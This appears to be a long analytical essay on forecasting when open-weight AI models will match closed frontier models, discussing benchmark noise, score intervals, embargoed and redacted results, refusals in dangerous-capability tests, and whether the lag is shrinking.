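Suppose evaluators test five closed models near a threshold but only two open-weight ones. Suppose also that scores have a random error of 2 points and both groups improve by 2 points a month. The first closed model will appear to cross the threshold about 1.2 months early, and the first open-weight model about 0.6 months early. The measured lag is therefore 0.6 months too long, which makes the forecast date about 18 days too late.

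The error disappears if both groups get the same number of tries and have equally noisy scores. It reverses if open-weight models get more tries. With five open-weight models and two closed ones, the lag would be 0.6 months too short and the forecast too early. Even with two tries each, the lag is again about 0.6 months too short if the open-weight scores have an error of 4 points, perhaps because fewer tests cover them. Slower progress among open-weight models has a similar effect, because each point gained by luck then equals more months of progress.

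Evaluators can reduce this error by testing the apparent winner again and using only the new score. Indeed's *Bootstrap confidence intervals for LLM evaluation* (2026) notes that medical studies lack this option, because researchers can't make a patient develop a disease again. Epoch AI runs most models 16 times on GPQA Diamond and 8 times on MATH Level 5. Even after 16 runs, one model's mean score was 55%, plus or minus 3 points, and that margin is more than half the distance between thresholds set five points apart. Repeated runs also can't correct for differences in test settings, which Epoch AI gave as the reason its result for that model differed from other published scores, because they average out only the luck of each run.

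### How precisely are the scores known?

The ECI scores of September 2026 come with 90% intervals. DeepSeek-R1 scores 139.7 (137.3 to 140.8), and GPT-5.5 Pro scores 161.7 (159.0 to 164.9). At a pace of 14 points a year, an error of 3 points equals 2.6 months of progress. For models that don't reason before answering, Epoch AI puts the pace at only 6 points a year, so the same error equals six months.

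Lags move in jumps because they depend on which models are paired. GLM-5.2's score of 152.0 pairs it with Gemini 3 Pro, the first closed model to reach that level, and gives a lag of 6.9 months. A score of 150.2, the bottom of its interval, would pair it with GPT-5 Pro and give a lag of 8.3 months. A score of 154.0, the top of the interval, would pair it with GPT-5.2 Pro and give a lag of 6.1 months.

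That calculation treats the closed models' scores as exact, but Gemini 3 Pro's interval is nearly as wide as GLM-5.2's. If their errors were independent, the difference between the two scores would be uncertain by 2.7 points either way, or 2.3 months at the average pace. The errors probably aren't fully independent, because the two models were scored on some of the same tests. A forecaster with the bootstrap samples can cancel any shared error by comparing the two models within each sample, as Epoch AI did for its four-month lag.

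Even a tiny error in a score near a threshold can change the measured lag by more than a month. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp scored 144.99, with an interval from 142.5 to 146.8, just short of the threshold of 145. The lag is therefore measured to the release of Kimi K2 Thinking 38 days later, which makes it 6.7 months instead of 5.5. The May 2025 version of R1 missed the threshold of 142 by three hundredths of a point, which added 58 days to the lag there. A forecaster can calculate the lag in every bootstrap sample and report the whole range, instead of deciding whether each model passed.

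The intervals changed a great deal between editions. Kimi K2.6's interval narrowed from 10.8 points in May 2026 to 3.2 in September. Much of the change probably comes from how Epoch AI anchors the scale. GPT-5 had an interval from 146.4 to 157.6 in May and none in September. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are now fixed points with no uncertainty, and that every other interval describes a model's position relative to them. Lags depend only on relative positions, so the narrower intervals are closer to what a forecaster needs.

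The error bars that Ho and colleagues drew around model scores show how far a score has to move before the fit gets 5% worse, so they are not probability ranges. The paper does give an ordinary 95% confidence interval for the pace of the frontier, 0.45 to 0.67 units a year on its original scale, around an estimate of 0.55. At the estimated pace, a gap of 0.2 units is a lag of 4.4 months, and the interval gives a range of 3.6 to 5.3 months. Uncertainty about the pace therefore changes the lag by less than a month either way, which is less than the effect of uncertainty about individual scores.

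### Removing DeepSeek-R1

Removing a release and recounting shows how much an estimate depends on it. Without DeepSeek-R1, an updated DeepSeek-V3 would have been the first open-weight model to cross the thresholds from 134 to 137, in March 2025, and Qwen3-235B would have been the first to cross 138 and 139, in April. The average lag on those six thresholds would rise from 2.7 months to 5.1.

| Thresholds | All releases | Without DeepSeek-R1 | Without any DeepSeek model |
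|---|---|---|---|
| 134 to 139 | 2.7 months | 5.1 months | 5.9 months |
| 132 to 141 | 3.4 months | 4.8 months | 6.3 months |
| 127 to 152 | 4.7 months | 5.3 months | 5.8 months |

Over all 26 thresholds, the change is much smaller. For Mythos Preview, the average lag of 4.7 months gives a catch-up date of 28 August 2026. Removing R1 moves the date to mid-September, and removing every DeepSeek model moves it to the beginning of October. A forecaster using only recent data in early 2025 would have been in a worse position, because R1 would have supplied most of the lags.

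This test shows only how far the estimate moves when DeepSeek's results are left out. It doesn't show what would have happened if DeepSeek had never existed, because other developers might have released their models sooner, or learned less without DeepSeek's published work and released them later. The table also understates how unusual R1 was, because a sample that includes it can't show how often such a release will happen again.

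### Pooling benchmarks

A forecaster who needs a lag for one narrow benchmark may have only two or three crossings to work with. Using only those makes the estimate very noisy, but averaging every benchmark together ignores real differences between them. A multilevel model is a compromise. It estimates an overall average and moves each benchmark's own average towards it, furthest where the data are thinnest:

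estimate = w × benchmark average + (1 − w) × overall average

w = τ² / (τ² + σ²/n)

In the second line, σ is the standard deviation of lags within a benchmark, τ is the standard deviation of the benchmarks' true average lags, and n is the number of independent lags on the given benchmark.

Suppose the overall average is 5 months, σ is 2.5 and τ is 1.5, and a cyber benchmark has two independent lags that average 9 months. Then w is 0.42 and the estimate is 6.7 months. With ten independent lags, w would be 0.78 and the estimate would be 8.1 months. For Mythos Preview, pooling moves the catch-up date based on the two lags from 7 January 2027 to late October 2026. The n in the formula has to be the effective sample size, because otherwise one release that crossed ten thresholds would look like strong evidence that the benchmark differs from the overall average.

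Epoch AI pools in this way when it fits the ECI. It gives each benchmark its own steepness and noise level, but uses all the benchmarks together to estimate how much these values usually vary. This keeps a benchmark with few results from getting an extreme value by chance. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* replaces the single score with separate scores for four skills, each with its own uncertainty, which would suit a forecaster who suspects that open-weight models trail further in some skills than in others.

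*How good is Mythos?* uses a simpler form of pooling to estimate how far Mythos Preview was ahead of the trend in AI capabilities. For each cyber benchmark with enough data, it fits a trend to earlier record scores and bootstraps the fit, then takes the median lead across benchmarks in each draw. Mythos Preview was an estimated 0.75 months ahead of the trend, with a 90th percentile of 2.6 months. If the draws for each benchmark are independent, that range is probably too narrow, because the same few models set the records on several benchmarks.

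The same analysis estimates an ECI score for Mythos Preview that puts it one month ahead of the trend, with a range from one month behind to 3.7 months ahead. That range is nearly five months wide for a single well-tested model, and it doesn't include the uncertainty in predicting the model's successor. Replacing one software benchmark with a better one, SWE-bench Pro, and adding several others raises the estimate to two months ahead. Then removing SWE-bench Pro lowers the score by 0.9 points, or about three weeks of progress.

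The 12 releases in the ECI table are enough for a rough prediction interval. If each release counts once, with its average lag, the logarithmic method gives a typical lag of 4.7 months and a 95% interval of 2.0 to 11.5 months for the next release's lag. That interval puts the catch-up date for Mythos Preview between early June 2026 and late March 2027. A much narrower range would require information that these releases don't contain.

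Pooling and resampling by model cannot remove an error that all the data share, such as inflated open-weight scores on public benchmarks or the omission of gaps that haven't closed. Adding more data with the same error makes the estimate look more certain without correcting it.

The interval also assumes that all 12 lags come from the same distribution, which looks doubtful. Average lags were 2.7 to 4.4 months for the five releases up to January 2025 and 5.0 to 8.0 months for the seven since then. Adding more releases from 2024 would narrow the interval without making it any more accurate for 2026.

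## Who can see which results, and when?

The 12 lags in the ECI table are the times between public release dates. But a model usually has its capability some time before its release, and a few people know about it weeks or months before everyone else. A forecaster who mixes up these dates, or who doesn't know what others have already measured, can be wrong by months even with a good benchmark and a large sample.

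### Four dates for one model

The first date is when a model gains the capability, which happens by the end of its training. The second is when employees or outside testers measure it. The third is when somebody publishes the result, and the fourth is when the public can use the model. The last two can come in either order, and some models are never released to the public.

GPT-5.5 is a typical case. SecureBio, which tests how much AI models know about dangerous biology, had access to two pre-release versions from 2 to 9 April 2026, and OpenAI released the model on 23 April. A version close to the final one therefore existed at least three weeks before the release. METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026, Anthropic announced the model on 7 April, and METR added the result to its public chart on 8 May. The model has no general release date because Anthropic didn't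 plan a general release.

Another company's model provides a fourth possible date for this level of cyber skill. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reports that AISI found GPT-5.5 about as capable as Mythos Preview at carrying out an attack, though slightly worse. By that assessment, the public could use a similarly capable model from 23 April, 16 days after Anthropic's announcement.

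A model's publication and release dates can be months apart. For OpenAI's o3, Epoch AI lists a publication date of 20 December 2024 and a release date of 16 April 2025, nearly four months later. The first open-weight model to reach o3's ECI score was Kimi K2.5, on 27 January 2026. The lag is 9.4 months from o3's release and 13.2 months from its publication. Epoch AI scored the version released in April, so the longer figure is right only if the version announced in December was already as good.

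Publication dates in such a table also need checking one by one. The November 2024 version of GPT-4o, for example, is listed with a publication date in May 2024, when OpenAI announced the original model. Pairing that date with the November version's score would place the score six months before that version came out.

Models that a company uses only internally are the hardest to assign a date. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on scores for three such models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, their training ended in July, August to September, and September to October 2026, respectively. Thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* recounts that Anthropic's August risk report described Model 2 as somewhat more capable than Claude Mythos 5 and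 that Anthropic intended it for internal use only. Outsiders learned of Model 2 within weeks of the end of its training, but they have no release date from which to measure a lag.

### Mixing clocks

Suppose a closed model first has a capability on 1 September and its developer announces the capability on 1 November. In the past, open-weight models caught up 6 months after a closed model first had a capability, or 4 months after its announcement. A forecaster can add either lag to either start date, which gives four combinations.

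| Start date | Plus 6 months (lag from existence) | Plus 4 months (lag from announcement) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 September (existence) | 1 March | 1 January |
| 1 November (announcement) | 1 May | 1 March |

Both consistent forecasts give 1 March. Adding the announcement lag to the date of existence gives 1 January, two months too early. Adding the existence lag to the announcement date gives 1 May, two months too late. In both cases the error equals the time the developer kept the capability to itself.

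Company employees and outside testers are more likely to make the first mistake. They know when a model first existed, but most published lags run from release to release, as AISI's do. An employee who adds AISI's four-month lag to the date training ended will expect open-weight models to catch up too soon. An outsider who hears an employee say that rivals are six months behind the company's internal models makes the second mistake by adding six months to the date of the next public announcement.

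Dating a model by when its score appeared is a smaller version of the second mistake. If the count starts on the day METR listed Mythos Preview instead of the day Anthropic announced it, the forecast based on Epoch AI's four-month lag moves from 7 August to 8 September 2026.

Even consistent clocks give the same forecast only if developers keep new capabilities private for as long as they used to. If the model in the example had existed since 1 July, the clock that starts at existence would give 1 January, while the one that starts at the announcement would still give 1 March. Which date is more accurate depends on whether followers advance mainly through their own research or by learning from what the leader makes available.

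No standard number of months converts one clock to the other. The delay was at least three weeks for GPT-5.5 and perhaps four months for o3. Release dates are the best default because most models have them and the published lags already use them. For Mythos Preview, the forecaster can use the announcement date and state how an earlier start would change the forecast.

### Results under embargo

Testers often get access to a model before its release on condition that they keep the scores private until an agreed date. Until then, the results are embargoed.

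When the embargo covers an open-weight model, outsiders keep treating a threshold as unmatched after the model has matched it. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that lags of 3, 6, 9 and 12 months are equally likely. A closed model crosses a threshold on 1 January. An open-weight model released on 1 April crosses it too, but the embargo bars the testers from saying so until August. In mid-July an outsider sees a gap that has been open for six and a half months, concludes that the lag must be 9 or 12 months, and predicts a match in mid-November, seven and a half months after the match happened.

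The error also affects other forecasts, because the outsider's records now contain a lag of more than 6.5 months where the true lag is 3. This makes the average lag too long and the next predicted catch-up date too late. For the outsider, the embargoed result is in effect a missing test, so the lag is better recorded as a range.

Slow publication has the same effect as an embargo. Anyone could download GLM-5.2 from 16 June 2026, but AISI didn't publish its finding that the model matched Claude Opus 4.6 on short cyber tasks until July. Until then, hardly anyone outside AISI could have known that this gap had closed. The delay was at most about six weeks, so an outsider's error would have been modest.

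An embargo on a closed model's result affects the start date instead. Outsiders who don't know that a closed model already has a capability will expect it later than they should, and every catch-up date they base on that expectation will be too late.

### Two forecasters with the same method

The capability in the earlier example existed on 1 September and became public on 1 November. On 1 October, a tester who has seen the embargoed result adds 6 months to 1 September and predicts that open-weight models will catch up on 1 March. An outsider extrapolating from the public trend on the same day expects a closed model with this capability to be announced on 1 January, adds 4 months, and predicts that open-weight models will catch up on 1 May.

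Their forecasts differ by two months, but they accept the same benchmark, past lags and formula, so debating the method would not resolve the disagreement. When the developer announces the model on 1 November, the outsider will move their forecast to 1 March, changing only the start date.

It would be unfair to rank the outsider and the tester by accuracy, because the tester has seen the results. Suppose each answers ten questions of the form "Has an open-weight model matched this closed model yet?", and the answer is yes for four of them. The outsider can't tell the ten cases apart and says 40% each time, while the tester says 99% or 1%. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where yes counts as 1 and no as 0. A lower score is better.

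The outsider scores 0.24 and the tester 0.0001. Someone who knew nothing and said 50% every time would score 0.25. The outsider's 40% was the best forecast anyone could make from public evidence, yet it improved on that score by only 0.01. Access to the results improved the tester's score by another 0.24. A fair comparison scores forecasters against others with the same access, or counts only forecasts made after the results came out.

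Combining their forecasts causes a different problem. Suppose the public evidence suggests a lag of 6 months and an embargoed result, taken alone, suggests 3 months, each with a standard deviation of 2 months. The outsider forecasts 6 months. Two testers who have seen the embargoed result correctly combine it with the public evidence, so each forecasts 4.5 months with a standard deviation of 1.4 months.

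An analyst who treats the three forecasts as independent would weight each by its precision, which is one divided by the variance. The weights are 0.25, 0.5 and 0.5:

(0.25 × 6 + 0.5 × 4.5 + 0.5 × 4.5) ÷ 1.25 = 4.8 months

The standard deviation of the combined forecast is 1 ÷ √1.25, or 0.9 months. But the analyst has counted the public evidence three times and the embargoed result twice. The testers had already combined these two pieces of evidence properly, so the right answer is still 4.5 months with a standard deviation of 1.4. This repetition moves the centre by only nine days, but it makes the margin of error a third too small, and each further tester who has seen the same result would shrink it again.

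The analyst can avoid this by combining evidence instead of forecasts. If the embargo prevents that, each tester can supply a second forecast that ignores the embargoed result, so the analyst can see how much of the difference comes from that result. This is hard because people can't easily ignore a number they have seen.

Forecasters with and without private access should say which of the four dates their start date and lags refer to. Those with private access should also say whether the unpublished results cover closed models, open-weight models or both, how recent the results are, who gave them access and on what terms, and whether the forecast depends on those results. Those without it should say when they last searched for results, which thresholds they counted as unmatched, and which strong open-weight models nobody has publicly tested against those thresholds.

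METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* is a useful model for the first kind of disclosure. It covers Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and lists the private material it drew on, including five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR also tried to mark each place where private evidence informed a conclusion. According to Mother Jones, METR disclosed for its November report that one co-author had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during the project.

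A tester who discloses having seen embargoed scores can give them away. If the tester then moves a forecast catch-up date from next spring to next week, readers can guess what the scores were. The tester can instead leave a dated forecast with a third party and publish it when the embargo ends.

### What companies publish and what they withhold

An embargo ends, but some results stay private for good, and the ones that do come out may be an unrepresentative selection.

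Anthropic scores its models on its own version of the ECI, the AECI, which combines public benchmarks with internal ones. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.7, the company placed Mythos Preview 5.8 AECI points above the trend of its earlier models, which had gained 13.6 points a year. That puts the model five months ahead of the trend, whereas *How good is Mythos?* estimated a lead of one month on the public index. Some of the difference may arise because Anthropic's trend includes only its own earlier models. The internal tests may account for the rest, but outsiders can't check because they can't run those tests on any model.

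If a company tunes its models towards its internal tests, or prefers to publish the tests on which they do well, its scores will be too high relative to those of open-weight models. A forecaster who compares an AECI score with the public ECI scores of open-weight models will then overestimate the gap and predict catch-up too late. If the whole difference between the two estimates for Mythos Preview came from the internal tests, the error would be about four months. It is safer to use internal scores only to compare one company's models with each other.

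Internal scores can also show a larger speed-up in AI progress than public ones. Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5 put the speed-up in the company's progress at 1.7 times. METR's estimate was higher, at 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), because it included new models that Anthropic hadn't released (Infobae, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026).

The extra models make little difference to a conversion from points to months. Anthropic had put its earlier pace at about 15.5 AECI points a year, or 8 points in 6.2 months. At 1.7 times that pace, gaining 8 points takes 3.6 months, and at 1.9 times it takes 3.3. An outsider who knew only about the released models would therefore be wrong by less than two weeks.

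The withheld evidence matters more for predicting what closed models will do next. METR's researchers worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and wrote a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove anything non-public, and METR writes that most of the evidence that had most informed the conclusions was redacted. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi writes that the removed material included the analysis of what might slow further progress.

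In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said details were redacted because they were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

The text left after the redactions may understate how fast Anthropic is moving, because the details most useful to a rival are probably about methods that worked. thezvi also reads the public report as weaker than the full case. If that is right, outsiders will expect the next closed-model capabilities too late, and their forecast dates for open-weight models to match them will also be too late. The redactions don't bias estimates of the lag itself, because METR's report doesn't measure how far behind open-weight models are.

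The case for this direction is not strong. METR notes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI later published richer data on its own research and found only a small increase in its models' rate of progress on a similar measure. Outsiders who assume that every closed developer has sped up as much as Anthropic could therefore expect the next capabilities too early.

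Anthropic's August risk report is a smaller example. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares its public and private versions. The public version described AI as speeding up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate of just under 2, and the company thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. The public wording was accurate, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean a factor of 1.5.

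Redactions aren't always important. The redactions in METR's evaluation of GPT-5 covered details of a checklist, some long extracts from the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report that METR had sent to OpenAI six days before the release. Sato, answering for METR in an online comment, confirmed that none of them affected the conclusions. Readers need to know whether a conclusion depends on the redacted text, and they can't judge that from the number of redactions.

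### Developers who have seen the questions

Access to a benchmark's questions can also distort the scores. OpenAI had access to some of the questions in FrontierMath, Epoch AI's private mathematics benchmark, and this may have distorted its models' scores. Having access doesn't prove that OpenAI trained its models on the questions, but a company can also gain an advantage by testing successive versions of a model on them and keeping the one that scores best.

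If the advantage is worth 6 points and the closed frontier rises by 2 points a month, every measured lag is three months too long. A forecast based on those lags can still give the right date for an open-weight model to reach the same score. But its date for reaching the same capability will be three months too late, because the closed model was 6 points weaker than its score suggested.

The problem affects only comparisons in which an OpenAI model set the closed frontier, such as the finding that Moonshot's Kimi K3 still trailed the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro on FrontierMath. A forecaster can recalculate the lags without OpenAI's models. This will shorten the lags even if the problem had no effect, because removing a closed model can only delay the date when a closed model first reached a given score. The recalculated lags are therefore lower bounds.

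A better test, as with contaminated public benchmarks, is to compare how each developer's models do on the questions OpenAI has seen and on those it hasn't. Using only the unseen questions would remove OpenAI's advantage, but the test would be smaller and its scores noisier.

### When a model refuses the test

Some benchmark results are missing because the model refused the tasks. The safety nonprofit SaferAI tried to compare Z.ai's GLM-5.2 with leading closed models on cyber and biology tasks. GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks about offensive cyber operations or potentially dangerous biology, but Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the cyber benchmark on it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The same article puts GLM-5.2 only a few months behind Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, but SaferAI has no complete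 cyber score for Opus 4.7 to support that comparison.

Data missing at random only make an estimate noisier, but refusals are concentrated in closed models and in dangerous subjects, the very subjects for which people want a catch-up date. Leaving out a closed model that refused makes the forecast date too early, as does leaving out any other closed model.

Counting refusals as wrong answers has the same effect. SecureBio's World Class Bio test has 96 questions that only a few specialists could answer. GPT-5.2 Pro refused about 16% of the questions and scored 63.2% on the rest. If each refusal counted as zero, it would score about 53%, close to GPT-5.5's 53.2%.

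If only answered questions count, GPT-5.2 Pro crossed a 55% threshold when OpenAI released it on 11 December 2025. If refusals count as zero, no closed model in SecureBio's results had crossed it by the release of GPT-5.5, more than four months later. Counting refusals as zero would therefore shorten the lag of the first open-weight model to reach 55% by more than four months.

Leaving out the refused questions can also bias the score. A model may refuse the questions that look most dangerous, and these may also be the hardest. Its score on the rest is then too high, which makes the lag too long and the forecast date too late. On SecureBio's test about human pathogens, GPT-5.4 refused 35% of the questions and scored higher on the rest than GPT-5.5's 64.7%. If it had scored exactly 64.7% on the rest, its score on the full test could be anywhere from 42%, with every refused question wrong,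 to 77%, with all of them right. For Claude Opus 4, which refused over 90%, the same kind of range would be more than 90 percentage points wide, and so almost useless.

A refusal doesn't always mean the model withheld help, either. When GPT-5.5 took SecureBio's tests on designing proteins with specialised biology software, it often declined and then suggested a harmless alternative that met many of the criteria for the original task. On one task it declined in every run and still earned marks. SecureBio's corrected score leaves out every run with a refusal, even when the model went on to complete the task.

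The best remedy is to test a version without safeguards, but only some evaluators can get one, and it may not be enough. OpenAI switched off its external biology filter for SecureBio, but GPT-5.5 still refused many of the protein tasks because OpenAI had also trained the model itself to refuse. An evaluator who has to use the public version should report the refusal rate and both scores, and a forecaster should calculate a catch-up date from each score.

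## Will the next lag resemble the past ones?

Adding a past lag to a new start date works only if lags are stable, and a lag can change even when the leading and trailing models both improve at a steady pace. Many people still assume that lags are stable. *Open Questions On Open Weights*, an Astral Codex Ten post, says that the closed frontier has been about 6 months ahead of the best open-weight model for several years and will probably stay there. The post counts on those months as time to warn people and prepare for dangerous open-weight models.

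### Two frontiers at different speeds

Suppose the closed frontier is g points above the open-weight frontier today. Closed models gain v points a year and open-weight models gain w. The closed frontier passed today's open-weight level g/v years ago, and the open-weight frontier needs another g/w years to reach today's closed level:

backward lag = g / v

forward lag = g / w

If closed models gain 15 points a year, open-weight models gain 10, and the gap is 8 points, the backward lag is 6.4 months and the forward lag is 9.6. If Claude Mythos Preview was 8 points ahead of the best open-weight model when it was announced, the backward lag gives a catch-up date of 19 October 2026 and the forward lag gives 25 January 2027. A forecaster who used the backward lag would therefore predict catch-up 3.2 months too early. If the two rates were swapped, the same mistake would make the prediction 3.2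 months too late. Multiplying the backward lag by v/w, the closed models' rate divided by the open-weight models' rate, corrects the error in both cases.

When closed models improve faster than open ones, the gap also keeps growing. If closed models gain 15 points a year and open models gain 10, a gap of 8 points grows to 13 after a year. Open models would take 9.6 months to match a closed model released today, but 15.6 months to match one released a year from now. A forecast that applies today's lag to next year's model would therefore predict catch-up too early.

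The correction requires an estimate of w, which is harder to estimate than v. In Epoch AI's data, closed models improve by 14 ECI points a year, but the speed of open-weight models varies widely depending on which releases the forecaster counts.

| How open-weight progress is measured | Points a year | Months to gain 8 points |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) to Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 15.6 | 6.2 |
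| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) to Kimi K3 | 11.9 | 8.1 |
| Line fitted to the 11 record-setting models from DeepSeek-R1 to Kimi K3 | 10.4 | 9.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 to GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | 8.8 | 10.9 |

DeepSeek released V3 and R1 less than four weeks apart, yet starting from V3 makes open-weight models look faster than closed ones. That start is misleading because it includes the one-off jump open-weight models made when they began to reason before answering. Closed models had made most of that jump before the period covered by the 14-point estimate. The fitted line is the safest of the four because it depends least on any single release. It implies that open-weight models are slower and that the backward lag should be multiplied by about 1.3.

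scaling01 calculated both lags in July 2026, though for Chinese and American models instead of open-weight and closed ones. The backward lag on the ECI trend lines was 6.1 months. Extending the Chinese line to 161, the estimated score of Mythos Preview, gave a catch-up date of 7 March 2027 and a forward lag of 11 months. The 90% band for that date ran from late December 2026 to mid-June 2027. Moonshot's own trend line was steeper than the national one and reached 161 on 23 December 2026.

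The choice of index can change which group appears to be improving faster. scaling01's trend lines show Chinese models overtaking American ones in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis index, but never on the ECI. scaling01 suspects that the Artificial Analysis tasks are easier to train for because they are so visible. If so, a forecaster who took w from that index would overestimate how fast capability is spreading and predict too early a date.

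### Models that are ahead of their trend

Part of the 11 months is because Mythos Preview was well above the trend of earlier closed models. People tend to ask for catch-up dates for such exceptional models. Few defenders worried about when someone would match GPT-5.1, an ordinary step up from GPT-5. A forecaster who applies the average lag across all models to an exceptional one will therefore tend to predict catch-up too early.

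If a closed model is a months ahead of its group's trend, and L is the forward lag for a model on the trend, then

forward lag = L + a × v/w

In its June 2026 newsletter, Epoch AI put Mythos Preview about 7 months ahead of trend on the Cyber ECI, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. AISI's lags of 4 to 7 months don't reflect this jump. If both groups advance at the same speed, adding 7 months gives a lag of 11 to 14 months, which puts catch-up between 7 March and 7 June 2027. Using the whole interval widens the range to November 2026 through December 2027.

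The size of the leap is uncertain. *How good is Mythos?* had estimated a lead of only 0.75 months in cyber capability. Much of the difference may come from the tests, since many of the benchmarks available in April were nearly saturated, according to Epoch AI's newsletter. ExploitBench and ExploitGym, which came out later, left room for Mythos Preview to score further ahead of other models.

The leap also seems to have been much larger in building exploits than in finding flaws. Epoch AI found a clear advance in building exploits but couldn't tell how much better the model was at finding flaws. Companies working with Anthropic reported far more vulnerabilities that spring, but they had also received up to $100 million in credits to look for them. In curl, a heavily audited code library, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. The startup AISLE claims that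 even small open-weight models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. Adding seven months is therefore reasonable for exploit development, but for finding flaws it could make the forecast date much too late.

The main argument against any such correction is that rivals matched the leap quickly. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 16 days after the Mythos Preview announcement, and the two models scored about the same on many cyber tests. Saturated tests made the models look closer than they were, and Epoch AI adds that some evaluators had tested an early version of Mythos Preview, weaker than the one Anthropic's partners received in April. On the Cyber ECI, GPT-5.5 was 2 to 3 months ahead of trend, so it had covered less than half of the leap.

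OpenAI did better in the next round of releases. It launched GPT-5.6 Sol a month after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5. Z.ai's download page for *GLM-5.3* lists GPT-5.6 Sol at 76.5% on ExploitBench and Fable 5 at 78.0%. On ExploitGym, it lists 293 solved tasks for GPT-5.6 Sol and 247 for Fable 5.

These cases show that one company's leap needn't depend on a secret only it holds, but they are weaker evidence of how fast followers can copy. Outside testers already had GPT-5.5 in early April, so OpenAI must have developed it in parallel, with far more computing power than Z.ai or Moonshot has.

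GLM-5.3 is better evidence because it is an open-weight model. In Anthropic's test, it completed almost as many browser exploits as Mythos Preview, less than five months after Mythos Preview was announced. Lambert went further and wrote that GLM-5.3 crossed the Mythos threshold "by all measures". Its results on longer attacks were weaker. Help Net Security reports that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multistage scenarios built by Irregular, the best result the firm had recorded for an open-weight model. Irregular had seen the same progression in closed models, beginning with GPT-5.2, which came out eight and a half months before the weights of GLM-5.3. A forecaster who assumes that followers copy every part of a leap at the same speed will probably predict too early a date for catching up on whole attacks.

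### Is the lag shrinking?

Analysts disagree about whether the lag is shrinking or growing. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, finds that catch-up time has halved with each generation of models. In the comparison of public and private benchmarks, however, the lag was shortest around January 2025 and has grown since.

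Cloutier and colleagues divide the history of language models into three eras: early scaling, reasoning, and agents that carry out long tasks with tools. They use a new set of benchmarks for each era because developers train towards a benchmark until it no longer separates their models. They convert each score to a percentage of the era's best result, then average a model's percentages to get its composite score. The lag is the time between an early closed model of the era and the first open-weight model to reach its composite score.

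| Era | Closed model | First open-weight model to match it | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early scaling | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1-405B, July 2024 | About 17, if the times halve |
| Reasoning | o1-preview, September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 version | 8.5 |
| Agents | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Kimi K2.6, April 2026 | 4.8 |
| Agents | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 6 |

For 2026, the two analyses nearly agree. Cloutier and colleagues' lags of 4.8 and 6 months fit the 4 to 6 months that the comparison of public and private benchmarks found on public ones, and all the benchmarks they name for the latest era are public too. The analyses disagree about early 2025. The public-private comparison measures the lag at each threshold separately, which puts the original DeepSeek-R1 4.3 months behind o1-preview. Cloutier and colleagues use a composite score for the reasoning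 era, and the same R1 was still 12.1 points behind on it. They therefore measured the lag to the release of DeepSeek's improved version in May, which makes it 8.5 months. The lag has fallen since then if it was 8.5 months, but risen if it was 4.3.

The two methods also count different closed models. The threshold method adds a lag whenever an open-weight model catches up with any part of the closed frontier, including the parts that o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro added later in the reasoning era. The era method ignores those later models and measures only how long open-weight models take to match the early ones, so it suits a forecast for a model that starts a new era. But people usually don't agree on when an era began until later. In April 2026, a forecaster could not have known whether Mythos Preview had started one.

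Other data don't settle the matter. ECI lags have risen since DeepSeek-R1, which supports the view that the lag has grown, but AISI's cyber lags have fallen, which supports the opposite view. Both views could be right if open-weight developers have concentrated on coding and cyber skills at the expense of others.

The halving is based on very few cases. If GPT-5.2 is the reference for the latest era, the lag falls from 8.5 months to 6, a drop of less than a third, and GPT-5.2 scored higher than Opus 4.5 on that era's own tests. The longer lag in the earliest era depends heavily on the choice of benchmarks. Llama 2-70B, which Meta released in July 2023, scored 113.6 on the ECI, slightly more than the 113.0 of the GPT-3.5 Turbo version released five weeks earlier. Both scores have uncertainty intervals more than ten points wide, but they give little support to a lag of 17 months.

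A forecaster who accepted the halving and treated Mythos Preview as the start of a new era would expect a lag of 2.4 to 3 months, which puts catch-up between 19 June and 7 July 2026. That forecast would have been at least three months too early on the Cyber ECI, where the gap was still open in mid-October. But on the SemiAnalysis composite, Kimi K3 may already have beaten Claude Fable 5, which is only 37 days older. Cloutier and colleagues still prefer Fable 5 for their daily work, partly because public benchmarks are easy to train for.

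More frequent closed releases have probably hidden some of the progress made by open-weight developers. The leading companies released a model every 120 days on average in the reasoning era and every 51 days in the era of agents. If improvements arrive evenly, a finished improvement waits on average half the interval between releases before the public sees it, so the average wait fell from 60 days to about 26. That change alone would have lengthened the measured lag by more than a month, even if open-weight developers worked as fast as before.

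Extending either trend is hard to justify because there are so few cases and their results differ so much. A forecaster can start from recent lags measured by one consistent method and then check whether any of their causes have changed.

### How followers catch up

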